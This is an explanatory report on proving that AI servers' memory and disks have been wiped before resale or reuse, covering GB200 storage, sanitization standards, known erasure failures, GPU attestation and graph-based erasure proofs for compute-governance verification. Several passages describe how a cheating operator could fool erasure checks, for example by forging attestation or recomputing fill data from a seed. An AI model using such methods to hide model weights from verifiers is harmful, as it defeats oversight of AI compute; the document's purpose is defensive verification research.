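# Verified wiping of memory and disks to show that AI chips have been cleared before transfer or reuse

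## What an AI server stores and why someone would want proof that it is empty

Verified wiping means destroying everything a computer stores, usually by overwriting it, and giving another party evidence that this was done. The idea comes from the security of small networked devices. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) treats it as a step an owner takes to remove malicious code before installing legitimate software. Engineers and policy researchers have since applied the idea to the servers that train and run AI models. Such a server may hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the saved state of a training run, customers' data, or code that an earlier operator deliberately left behind.

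Verified wiping involves a *prover*, who operates the machine and claims to have cleared it, and a *verifier*, who checks that claim without trusting the prover's hardware or software. Deleting files does not prove that the machine is empty, because deletion usually removes a directory entry and leaves the data in place, and because any list of empty directories comes from the machine under suspicion. The verifier has to start by establishing which physical parts can hold data, how much they can hold, and for how long.

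### The stores in one compute tray

*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the Amodo Design blog, counts anything that stores information as memory, from processor registers to disks. By that definition, a single AI server has a lot of memory in many places. One example is a compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 generation, a single server unit that shares a rack with seventeen others. NVIDIA's user guide for the DGX GB200 (2025) lists two Grace processors, four Blackwell GPUs (the accelerators that do the AI arithmetic), five solid-state disks and six network cards for each tray.

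| Store | Capacity in one tray | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU registers and first-level memory | about 0.5 MB in each processing block | loses contents |
| GPU second-level cache | 504 MB | loses contents |
| Processor caches | about 390 MB | loses contents |
| HBM, the fast memory beside each GPU | 744 GB | loses contents |
| DRAM, the processors' main memory | 960 GB | loses contents |
| Memory on the two BlueField-3 network cards | 64 GB | loses contents |
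| Four data disks (SSDs) | 15.36 TB | keeps contents |
| Boot disk (SSD) | 1.92 TB | keeps contents |
| Flash storage on the two BlueField-3 cards | 336 GB | keeps contents |
| Firmware chips | mostly megabytes each | keeps contents |

Several of these totals are sums across the tray's two NVIDIA "Superchips", each of which has 372 GB of HBM and up to 480 GB of DRAM. HPE's specification for the newer GB300 rack, which uses the same Grace processor, lists 512 GB of DRAM on the board, of which 480 GB is usable. If the GB200 boards match, each tray carries another 64 GB of DRAM that software cannot ordinarily use.

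The smallest and fastest stores are on the chips and hold values only while a calculation needs them. Each GPU has more than a hundred copies of a processing block called the streaming multiprocessor. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*, each block has 65,536 32-bit registers (256 KB) and another 256 KB of combined cache and shared memory. All the blocks on a GPU share a 126 MB cache. Blackwell also adds a separate on-chip store for matrix arithmetic, Tensor Memory, which *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) describes as a way to reduce demand on the registers and shared memory. Together with the processor caches, whose sizes HPE gives, the on-chip stores of a whole tray total between 1 and 2 GB.

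The four data disks in a tray work as one volume, which may hold copies of data that nobody deliberately saved there. If an operator has turned on caching, the system copies training data to the volume the first time a job reads it from shared storage. NVIDIA describes this caching as transparent to users and applications. The volume can also hold temporary checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) until the system moves them to shared storage.

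Network cards also store data and are easy to overlook. A BlueField-3 card is a small computer with up to sixteen Arm processor cores, and it runs its own Ubuntu Linux. NVIDIA lists a 128 GB disk and another 40 GB of flash storage on each card, in addition to the flash chips for its firmware and its management controller. The dual-port 400 Gb/s model has 32 GB of working memory. NVIDIA sells the card partly on its isolation from the host processor, but because of that isolation, a program running on the host may be unable to overwrite the card's storage.

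An AI server also holds firmware, the software that is stored in chips on the boards and starts before any operating system. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* lists separate versions for the management controller, four programmable logic chips, the boot firmware, the network cards and a security chip that checks other firmware. These chips store little data. Supermicro specifies 64 MB of flash for the boot firmware on a comparable tray. Dell's "statement of volatility" for an ordinary server lists 32 MB for the boot firmware and 8 GB of flash for the management controller. It names the parts that keep data without power, down to the 16 bytes that hold a password. A verifier would want a similar chip-by-chip list for every tray.

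By the table's figures, about nine tenths of a tray's capacity keeps its contents when the power goes off. A rack of eighteen such trays stores roughly 350 TB. samdorey uses a figure of 500 TB per rack. The choice of disks may explain much of the difference, since Lenovo offers a GB300 tray with up to eight 4 TB data disks. The rack also holds nine switch trays, which carry traffic between the GPUs and have their own firmware. NVIDIA gives the size of these firmware images as 225 KB to 65 MB.

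### Where a large model would fit

A model's size in storage is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 1 TB.

Neither the HBM nor the DRAM in a GB200 tray can hold a model of this size alone. The HBM is 256 GB short and the DRAM is 40 GB short, but together they have more than enough room. The boot disk could hold the whole model, and the data disks together could hold fifteen copies. The flash storage on the two BlueField-3 cards could hold about a third of it. On-chip caches and firmware chips are too small to matter for a model of this size.

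Small changes in the assumptions can change these answers. Blackwell GPUs can calculate with four-bit numbers, and the same model stored at half a byte per parameter takes 500 GB, which fits in either the HBM or the DRAM. The Lenovo GB300 tray has 1.15 TB of HBM, enough for the one-byte version. A checkpoint from which training can continue is much larger than the weights, because the training algorithm keeps several more numbers for every parameter. At ten bytes per parameter, it would need 10 TB, and only the data disks in a tray could hold it. But the whole rack has 13.4 TB of HBM, so a prover who could spread the checkpoint over all 72 GPUs would not need a disk.

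Hostile code can fit in a few megabytes, which a firmware chip provides. An encryption key takes about 32 bytes. Whether an unwiped area matters therefore depends on what someone fears it might contain.

### Who wants the machine cleared

The seller of a used server wants its own secrets gone. Until the handover it controls the machine and can run whatever erasure it likes, so it has no one else to convince. But it can't be sure that the disk destroyed the old data rather than only reporting that it had. It needs evidence that the next holder cannot recover anything, and it can tolerate almost no leftover keys or passwords. Owners without such evidence may keep the part. For the DGX-1, an older AI server, NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* offered customers the right to keep components that they could not give up because sensitive data might remain in them. This works for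 a failed component but less well in a sale, where the parts that may hold data include the accelerator boards the buyer is paying for. A customer who rents a server and then leaves it also wants its secrets gone, but lacks the seller's control over the machine. In this case the roles apply in full, with the data centre's operator as prover and the departing customer as verifier.

A buyer, by contrast, worries that something harmful has come with the machine. Trujillo-Rasua writes that when small devices change owners, erasure protects the confidentiality of the previous owner's data and gives the new owner proof that no malicious software remains. The buyer cannot get that proof by asking the machine to read out its memory, since code already in control can return whatever a clean machine would return. Following an argument by Perito and Tsudik, Trujillo-Rasua treats erasure as a form of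 attestation, meaning evidence about a machine's state for a remote party. If every writable location holds known data, no room is left for malware. The argument is sound for a device with one programmable memory, but on a GB200 tray it applies only to the stores that were wiped. Hostile code would survive a change of owner in the stores that are hardest to reach, the firmware chips and the network cards, so proof that all the HBM and disks are clean gives a buyer little assurance about the firmware.

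If states agree to limit what anyone may train or run, a third party, the agreement's verifier, also wants proof of wiping. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) suggests that such an agreement might, among other rules, require developers to report AI systems during and after training and to deploy only systems on an approved list. The verifier wants to know that no undeclared model or training state carries over from one use of a machine to the next, so it needs an upper limit on the number of bytes that could have survived. Cankaya's general standard for verification is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Here, "too small" can be taken to mean smaller than any model, or useful part of a model, worth hiding. An unwiped 64 MB firmware chip could ruin the buyer's assurance but barely weaken the verifier's,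 although code in that chip might still interfere with the next check.

Unlike a buyer or seller, the verifier of an agreement also has to rule out that the data was copied off the tray before the wipe and restored afterwards. NVIDIA notes that primary checkpoints typically go to shared storage outside the rack, so a complete copy could still exist a few metres from an empty tray.

### The hardest case: rival states

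How strict the evidence must be depends on whom the verifier trusts. A buyer who distrusts the seller but trusts NVIDIA may accept a report that the chip signs with a key installed at the factory. Cankaya, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deliberately assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government acting with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret. The verifier in this case is a similar alliance on the other side that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

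Cankaya treats any information-processing chip as permanently untrusted, even after inspection, unless the relying party made and assembled it at home. He also expects that neither side will rely on commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or their own. A signed report from inside the server is therefore weak evidence. samdorey likewise requires that a check of a wipe work without the verifier trusting the prover's hardware. The check also must not let the verifier read the prover's disks, since the verifier could use that access to spy. Wiping helps here because the data written over the old contents contain no secrets, and questions about them need not reveal any.

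Even under this severe assumption, the verifier can count trays and follow cables, though it cannot see inside a chip, because Cankaya supposes that guards and sensors watch who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and what crosses the perimeter. He also supposes that a cheating state wants to stay undetected. He cites Aumann and Lindell's work on such "covert adversaries" and argues that a check deters cheating once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A wipe check therefore does not have to make hiding data impossible, provided that getting caught is damaging and reasonably likely.

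This relaxation depends on telling cheating from malfunction, and a single wrong value from memory may be the result of a random bit flip. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. His paper is a working draft that invites correction. Most sales of used servers will never involve rivals of this kind, but the worst case is still useful to design for because a method that works there also works between parties who trust each other more.

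### One wipe before a transfer, or many between jobs

A seller, buyer or export inspector needs one wipe, at a known time, on a machine that is about to go out of use, so it matters little whether the wipe takes an hour or a day. A server in a shipping crate has no power, so its HBM, DRAM and caches lose their contents without any protocol. The owner can also remove the data disks before shipping. That leaves the flash storage on the network cards, the firmware chips and, if it is not removed, the boot disk.

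A verifier who monitors a working data centre may instead want a wipe between one computing job and the next, so that each job starts only from what the prover has declared. The machine is then reused immediately with its disks still in place. Its volatile memory matters as much as its other storage, because neighbouring machines are running and could hold a copy of the contents in their own memory. The time a wipe takes also matters. samdorey estimates 43 minutes to wipe a GB200 tray without its disks and about a day with them. If a tray runs week-long jobs, wiping it after each one takes about an eighth of its time with the disks and less than half a per cent without them.

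## Erasure that rests on the device's own word

The simplest way to clear a server is to have it clear itself and accept its report that it has finished. Most owners do this when they retire equipment, and the standards for disposing of storage assume it. But the evidence of success comes from the same hardware that held the data, so a verifier can rely on it only as far as they trust that hardware and its maker.

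### Four ways to clear a machine

Overwriting replaces the contents of every address the machine can reach, using ordinary write commands. It suits DRAM and HBM, where an address normally stays tied to the same physical cells. A flash disk, however, has to erase old data before it can reuse the cells, and it can only erase in large blocks. To save time, its controller (the small processor that runs the disk) writes the new version somewhere else and marks the old one as stale. A program can therefore overwrite every address on the disk and still leave old data in cells that no address points to.

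Cutting the power clears DRAM and HBM, which hold each bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the machine keeps refreshing it.

A disk's built-in sanitize command has the controller do the erasing, because the controller can reach cells that ordinary writes cannot. The storage trade association SNIA (2023) lists three techniques. The controller can overwrite all accessible media, which is slow on a large disk; erase the flash block by block, which SNIA estimates takes seconds to minutes for a whole SSD; or destroy an encryption key.

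Key destruction, also called cryptographic erase, works only on disks that encrypt everything they write. The controller keeps the key inside the disk and erases the disk by replacing that key, which takes a few seconds whatever the disk's capacity. The old data stay in the flash, but nobody can read them without the old key.

Erasing the key is enough for a seller who wants secrets gone, as long as no copy of the key survives. It offers much less assurance to a verifier who suspects that the prover wants to keep the data. The disk still holds the encrypted data, and a prover who had saved the 32-byte key would need only a way to read the raw flash to recover it.

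### What the standards ask for

In the United States, the usual reference is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The same disk can therefore count as clean against one opponent and not against another. Chandramouli and Hibbard's public draft of July 2025 distinguishes three methods:

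| Method | What it achieves | The device afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Replaces data in all storage that a user can address; stops recovery through the ordinary interface | Usable |
| Purge | Makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Makes recovery infeasible in the same sense, for example by melting or burning the device | Unusable |

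Blancco, which sells erasure software, describes "clear" in the same terms in its account of the final edition. The limit to storage "that a user can address" matters a great deal for flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach only 900 GB, though old data may sit anywhere in the full 1,024 GB. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times (up to 39 in some procedures) and recommends purging or destroying the disk instead.

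For most technical detail, NIST now refers readers to IEEE 2883, a standard published in August 2022. It sets out techniques for each type of storage and interface, whereas the NIST text gives general definitions. According to SNIA, a sanitize operation covers the entire device, including its caches and the controller's memory, and the disk accepts no reads or writes until the operation succeeds. IEEE 2883 also contains binding requirements, which some earlier standards lacked. SNIA's slides on the standard call claims of compliance "meaningless" without such requirements. A companion document, IEEE 2883.1 (2025), recommends how to use these methods before reuse, resale or disposal.

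These standards help an honest owner choose the right command, but they give an outsider little to check. Under the NIST draft, the owner verifies a clear or a software-driven purge by checking the tool's completion status, any errors and the health of the device. Chandramouli and Hibbard say there is no need to sample the disk's contents afterwards unless the organisation requires it. The owner then fills in a certificate with the serial number and the method, and whoever did the checking signs it. This process relies on trusting the device, and the draft acknowledges that users may find it "difficult or impossible" to know how a disk carries out the command.

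The draft includes a sample of the statement a vendor might publish about key destruction, and the example shows why a success message can be weak evidence of erasure. The fictional disk keeps its logs after the erase. If it finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success as long as the rest of the operation worked. A copy of the key might survive in the damaged cells.

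### Where erasure has failed

The best-known test of erasure on flash disks used hardware that is now more than fifteen years old. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei and colleagues (2011) erased twelve drives and then read the flash chips directly, bypassing the controllers. Eight drives reported support for the built-in erase command of the time. One of them encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the erasure. Of the other seven, four erased reliably, two had a bug that stopped the command from working unless the drive had recently been reset, and one reported success but left all its data intact.

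Overwriting the whole drive twice usually erased the data, although one drive still held about one per cent of its old data after twenty passes. Overwriting individual files failed on every drive.

Disks in current AI servers use a newer interface, NVMe, which gained a dedicated sanitize command in 2017. IEEE 2883 has since specified what such a command must do. Neither change shows that a particular drive model carries out the command correctly. Wei and colleagues found the faults only because they read the flash chips directly, and the worst drive in their sample would have passed a status check of the kind the NIST draft recommends.

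Cutting the power also does not erase DRAM immediately. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman and colleagues (2008) cut the power to several computers and found that, at normal temperatures, the memory took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose its contents completely. When they chilled the memory modules to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, less than one per cent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes. This gave them time to move a module to another machine and recover disk-encryption keys from it.

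Processor makers have since introduced memory encryption, which defeats this attack in systems that use it. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an engine on the processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with a temporary key, so a stolen module would contain only ciphertext. This defence assumes that the attacker is a thief, but in a wipe check the suspect is the operator, who might restore power after a few seconds or keep the memory cold on purpose. A verifier who relies on a power cut therefore has to control how long it lasts and how cold the memory gets.

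No one appears to have published a test of how long HBM keeps its contents after power loss. HBM is a form of DRAM, so its charge should leak away too, probably faster in a chip that is hot from use. An HBM stack can't be removed and chilled separately, because it is sealed into the same package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe probing HBM inside the package as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But an operator could restore power and read the memory through the GPU without opening the package, unless the GPU's start-up code erased it first.

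A laboratory could measure how long HBM retains data without power by filling it with a known pattern, cutting the power for increasingly long periods, and reading back what remained. The start-up code would have to leave the memory unchanged, or the test could show only that the code had cleared it. Until someone runs this test, leaving a tray without power for many minutes is a sensible precaution, but the 2008 figures do not show how much margin it gives.

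The third failure involved GPUs whose power stayed on. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed *LeftoverLocals*, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, the small fast store inside each processing block, between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left. On one AMD card, the researchers collected about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of the victim's program. This added up to about 181 MB for a single query to a language model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

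By the time the flaw was disclosed, Apple had fixed some of its devices, and Qualcomm and Imagination had released patches for some of theirs. AMD planned an optional setting that would clear the memory between programs. NVIDIA said that its GPUs were not affected, so the flaw does not apply to a GB200 tray. But it shows that a GPU can be sold for years without clearing some of its memory between users, and that outsiders may be the ones who notice.

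### What NVIDIA's confidential mode clears and signs

Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential-computing mode, which offers something stronger than a status message. The mode extends a *trusted execution environment* to the GPU. Such an environment is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner and from everything else on it, including the operating system. A customer can then run a model on a rented server without the operator seeing the data.

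The H100's confidential computing mode needs a CPU with the same kind of protection. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists versions of this protection from Intel, AMD and Arm. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the virtual machine encrypts everything it sends to the GPU.

An operator can turn the mode on or off with a software tool, but Gu and colleagues note that the new setting takes effect only after the GPU resets. In ordinary use, this reset also wipes the GPU's HBM. NVIDIA designed it to do so, and to return the registers and on-chip memory to a known state, before the next customer gets the GPU.

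*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves data in its HBM unencrypted, whereas the later Blackwell B100 encrypts both its HBM and the links between GPUs. Cloud providers did not yet offer the B100 in this mode, so the paper did not test its performance. If a Blackwell GPU discards its memory key at every reset, then a reset also erases HBM by key destruction, and any data the scrub missed would be unreadable.

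The signed report is a separate feature. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU at the factory. According to Gu and colleagues, whose analysis draws partly on NVIDIA's patents, only a security processor inside the GPU can use this key, and the key that signs the reports is derived from it. A customer checks the signature against certificates that lead back to NVIDIA.

The report contains *measurements*, which are hashes or readings that the customer compares with expected values. On Hopper, these measurements establish the GPU's identity and the authenticity of its firmware, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA has extended the report to cover the configuration of the GPUs and the four switches between them. The processor adds its own signed measurement, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance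 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes as covering the software loaded at launch.

These items cover identities, firmware, software and settings, but not the contents of the HBM. Based on these descriptions, a GPU full of model weights would produce the same measurements as an empty one running the same firmware with the same settings.

### From "the report is signed" to "the chip is cleared"

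A valid signature can support a conclusion about memory only if the signing key is secret, the firmware works correctly, the report is relevant to what the memory holds, and no other storage on the board matters.

The secrecy of the key is the easiest of these assumptions to accept in ordinary business, because extracting a key from a GPU's fuses takes skill and equipment that a seller of used servers is unlikely to have. Misuse of keys at the factory is harder to rule out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, could sign a report with any contents without having the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each control the certificates for their own products. She also regards physical attacks on the processor's side of the system as fairly easy for a state. One method is to put a device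 on the wires between a processor and its memory and record the data passing between them.

Nertney explains that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and that the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset. This stops a seller from installing a version that pretends to scrub. But a signature only identifies who wrote the code and doesn't show that the code works. Nobody had tampered with the disk that kept all its data in Wei and colleagues' test.

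Outsiders also have few ways to examine NVIDIA's code. Most of the components behind the confidential mode are closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what they do from patents and from intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU. They could not establish which of two security processors produces the report, because a talk by NVIDIA staff contradicts the company's patents. They thought this made no difference to security, since both processors sit inside the trusted part of the chip, but a rival state's engineers might be more concerned about it.

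The report is only indirect evidence of what is in memory. If the firmware scrubs memory at every reset and the report shows that this firmware is running, a verifier can infer that memory was empty after the last reset, but not that nothing has been loaded since. Gloria Z raises the same problem for software, where a measurement taken at launch may no longer describe the machine an hour later. To use the report as evidence of a wipe, the verifier would have to see the reset happen, immediately request a report containing a fresh random number (so that the prover cannot replay an old report), and make sure that nobody uses the GPU before the handover.

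A better arrangement would run the wiping program itself inside the trusted environment. The processor would sign a measurement of a published program that only fills the GPU's memory, reads it back and reports the result. This would provide evidence about the memory's contents, at least for the memory that the program can address. The evidence would still depend on the signing key and the underlying firmware.

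The last condition, that no other store matters, fails on any AI server. HBM makes up less than four per cent of the storage in a GB200 tray. A GPU's report doesn't cover the SSDs, the flash in the network cards or the management controller. It also leaves out most of the DRAM, because the processor's measurement covers only one virtual machine. As Gloria Z notes, the operator could start a second virtual machine beside the first, and neither would detect what the other was doing. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend asking the vendor for a statement of volatility like Dell's, but warn that vendors describe volatility differently.

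NVIDIA's eight-GPU release also supports only AMD and Intel processors. A GB200 tray uses Grace processors, so the procedure would need changes to work there.

### Who can accept a signed report

These gaps are tolerable for an ordinary resale. The seller and the buyer both trust NVIDIA enough to trade its products, and neither expects the other to forge a factory key. A sensible approach would be to purge or remove the disks, clear the network cards and the management controller by their makers' procedures, reset the GPUs, and keep the signed reports with the certificates. A large seller could also read the raw flash of a few drives of each model, as Wei and colleagues did.

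Carelessness is probably a greater danger in this market than forgery. In a 2026 survey by Blancco, over 30 per cent of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still held data. Blancco sells data-erasure software, so its figures deserve some caution.

The signed report helps the buyer more than the seller because it measures firmware, where hostile code is most likely to survive a wipe. It can give the buyer good evidence that a used H100 runs genuine NVIDIA firmware, but the seller has to rely on the reset.

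Rival states have reasons to refuse the whole arrangement, since in Cankaya's worst case governments can pressure their own vendors. NVIDIA might sign false reports if its home government is the prover, and its closed firmware might contain a way to read the prover's models if that government is the verifier. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable in a treaty. The physical attacks that NVIDIA's design leaves out of scope are also much more realistic for a government with its own laboratories and unlimited access to the machines.

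Trusted hardware still has advantages, and Gloria Z argues both for and against it. It already exists in commercial products, runs at close to full speed, and can prove facts about a computation without revealing the data. Companies such as Apple and Google use it to offer private AI services, so they have a reason to find and fix its faults. It could also be made less secret, since projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips that anyone can inspect, although the factories that make the chips remain hard to check.

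Trusted hardware could also be useful under Cankaya's own standard for deterrence. A state that forged reports at scale would need help from people at the vendor, any of whom could reveal the scheme. A signed report might therefore raise the chance of detection, even for a verifier who would never rely on it alone.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware designed from the start for parties that don't trust each other. An open-source processor would monitor each accelerator, inside an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it. Both sides could audit the design, which is much harder with firmware on a proprietary chip.

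Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* applies the idea to HBM. It proposes placing a small open-source chip, or chiplet, directly beneath each HBM stack, where it can observe the traffic to and from the memory. The chiplet could sign several kinds of evidence about a workload, including a snapshot of the memory, which NVIDIA's report lacks. After a wipe, the verifier could compare the snapshot with the data that should be there, without trusting the GPU. The chiplet's position would make it hard to tamper with. Because several accelerator makers use standard HBM, one design might work in many products.

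Even with the chiplet, both sides would still have to trust that the factory built the published design and that nobody had copied the chiplet's key. A snapshot of HBM would also leave out the GPU's caches and everything elsewhere on the tray, so the disks would need a separate check.

Time is a more immediate obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such hardware into all the leading accelerators, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for frontier AI development to stop using the older chips. If manufacturers started in late 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. The chips transferred in the meantime will be those already in use, which could not have the new parts built in.

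For existing machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a separate device into a spare slot to read the HBM directly, which NVIDIA's GPUs allow. They note that the confidential mode currently blocks such reads and that, without it, a sophisticated prover might fake the replies, because they pass through several components on the way to the device. A verifier in this position needs a test that the machine can pass only if its memory holds the expected data. Erasure proofs that need no trusted chip are based on this principle.

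## Proving erasure by filling memory with data the verifier knows

In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier makes a machine fill its memory with data that the verifier can predict and the machine cannot compress, then tests whether the data are there. Storing these data takes all of the machine's memory, so it has no room to keep what it held before.

The exchange has four steps:

1. Fill: the verifier sends fresh random data, or a short random seed from which the machine generates data, and the machine writes the result to every location.
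2. Challenge: the verifier picks a location at random and asks for its contents.
3. Deadline: the verifier times the reply and rejects it if it is late, because a prover with time to spare could recompute a missing value or fetch it from another machine.
4. Check: the verifier compares the reply with the value that belongs at that location, and repeats the challenge for other locations.

### A protocol for small sensors

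Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea for cheap devices such as wireless sensors in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They assume that the verifier knows how much writable memory the device has and that nobody has changed its hardware. A small read-only memory holds the routines that run the protocol, so malware can read but not alter them. The device communicates only with the verifier during the protocol. They otherwise put no limit on what the malware can do.

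In the simplest version, the verifier sends as many random bits as the memory can hold, and the device stores them all before sending any back. If the memory has *n* bits and *b* bits of malware survive, the device has only *n* − *b* bits in which to record the verifier's data. Those bits can take 2^(*n*−*b*) different values, but the verifier could have sent any of 2^*n* possible sequences, so the device can return at most one in every 2^*b* of them correctly. For malware of only 16 bytes, the chance of passing is at most 1 in 2^128.

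Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also have the device prove the same thing with a short reply, a keyed checksum of the data called a message authentication code. The key is the last part of the random data. The device cannot begin the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to have stored everything before it. An ordinary hash would not work, because a cheating device could compute it piece by piece as the data arrived and keep none of the data. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the function.

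*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) points out that the security argument for the checksum is informal and does not specify what properties the checksum function needs. The version that returns all the data does not have this weakness.

Neither version needs a tight deadline. The device cannot recompute truly random data, however long it has, and the ban on communication prevents it from getting outside help. The verifier needs a deadline if it drops the ban or lets the device generate its own fill data.

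These assumptions are harder to meet on an AI server. The verifier may not know the true size of the memory, because flash disks contain spare cells. The wiping program and its drivers run from ordinary memory, so the fill cannot cover the part they occupy. A server also has fast links to many other machines that could help it cheat.

### Streaming the fill or generating it

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) keeps the streamed fill but replaces the checksum with timed questions about random blocks. The proof for this version requires no assumptions about hash functions or how fast a cheater can compute. With 256-bit blocks, it leaves a margin for hidden data of only about one bit per block, or 0.4 per cent of the memory.

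The drawback of streaming the fill is the amount of data to send. samdorey estimates that sending 500 TB to a rack over a 400 Gb/s link would take two to three hours, and chose to generate the fill on the machine instead. But at the same speed, sending the 1.7 TB needed to fill the HBM and DRAM in one GB200 tray would take only about 34 seconds, while samdorey estimates that generating it would take 43 minutes. Streaming is therefore worth investigating further for volatile memory, if the verifier can supply a fast link to every tray at once.

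The verifier would need equipment that produces 50 GB of random data per second for each tray. It could generate the data by expanding a seed with a cipher, showing the prover only the output and keeping the seed secret. The verifier could then regenerate any block later from the seed instead of storing all the data.

Generating the fill data on the machine needs almost no traffic, because the verifier sends only a seed and the machine returns a short value for each challenge. But the prover then knows the seed too, and could use it to regenerate the data when challenged instead of storing it.

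### Why a short seed is not enough

Hashing the seed together with each location's number and storing the result there is the obvious way to generate a fill, but it does not prove erasure. A cheater could keep only the seed, use the rest of the memory for something else, and compute the right hash whenever a challenge arrived. A modern processor computes a hash in well under a microsecond, too quickly for a verifier to catch with any practical network deadline.

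The counting argument fails if the fill is generated from a seed, because 32 bytes are enough to describe the whole fill. Perito and Tsudik raised this objection to an earlier scheme for sensors, which filled memory from a seed in the verifier's challenge.

A chain of hashes is better but still fails. If each value is the hash of the one before it, the millionth value takes a million hashes to compute from the seed. But a cheater can free 90 per cent of the memory by storing only every tenth value, and can then compute any other with at most nine hashes. The fill therefore needs a structure in which some values are slow to recover whichever ones the cheater keeps.

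### A toy graph with eight labels

Such a structure can come from a directed graph, a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each node has a label, which the machine computes by hashing the node's number together with the labels of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it:

L(*v*) = H(*v* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ))

Here ‖ means writing one value after another. The verifier's seed selects the hash function H, so labels from an earlier session are useless.

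The following graph has eight nodes and fills a memory with four slots. The machine computes the labels in order. The last column gives the number of hashes a cheater needs to recover a final label if it kept the other three.

| Node | Parents | Memory after this step | Hashes to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | L1, –, –, – | |
| 2 | 1 | L1, L2, –, – | |
| 3 | 2 | L1, L2, L3, – | |
| 4 | 3 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | |
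| 5 | 1, 4 | **L5**, L2, L3, L4 | 5 |
| 6 | 2, 5 | L5, **L6**, L3, L4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3, 6 | L5, L6, **L7**, L4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4, 7 | L5, L6, L7, **L8** | 5 |

Labels 1 to 4 exist only to make the others harder to compute, and samdorey calls such intermediate labels "scaffolding". Each of labels 5 to 8 overwrites a scaffolding label that the calculation no longer needs, so the graph never needs more than four slots, plus a little working space for the hash. Bursuc and colleagues call this *in-place* construction. It matters because the fill would not cover any extra memory used to build it.

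If a cheater discards L7 to free a slot and the verifier then asks for it, the cheater must compute four hashes. It still has L6 but also needs L3, which it can get only by computing L1, L2 and L3 in turn before the final hash for L7.

A cleverer cheater would keep some of the intermediate values. If it stores L2, L5 and L8, it can answer two of the four possible challenges immediately. It can compute L6 with one hash. L7 needs three hashes (L3, L6 and L7), but two processor cores could compute L3 and L6 at the same time, so it takes only two sequential steps. This strategy requires considerably less work than the table suggests.

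A cheater who stores only three labels will always need at least two steps to answer for some slot. To answer for a slot in one step or none, the cheater must have kept either its final label or the scaffolding label that used to be there, and three labels can satisfy this for at most three of the four slots. A security proof for a larger graph must likewise cover every possible choice of stored labels.

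### Making every missing label expensive

The 2011 paper *One-Time Computable Self-Erasing Functions* by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs was the first to base an erasure proof on graphs. Its proof uses a *pebbling* game, in which a player may put a pebble on a node only when all its parents already have pebbles. Pebbles represent memory and moves represent time. A player with too few pebbles has to keep removing some and placing them again, just as a cheater has to recompute labels.

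According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, their protocol can cover the full memory, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the memory's size. The 960 GB of DRAM in a GB200 tray would hold 30 billion labels of 32 bytes each. Squaring that number gives about 9 × 10^20 hashes, which would take thousands of years even at several billion a second. A 2014 protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias needs much less computation but can guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

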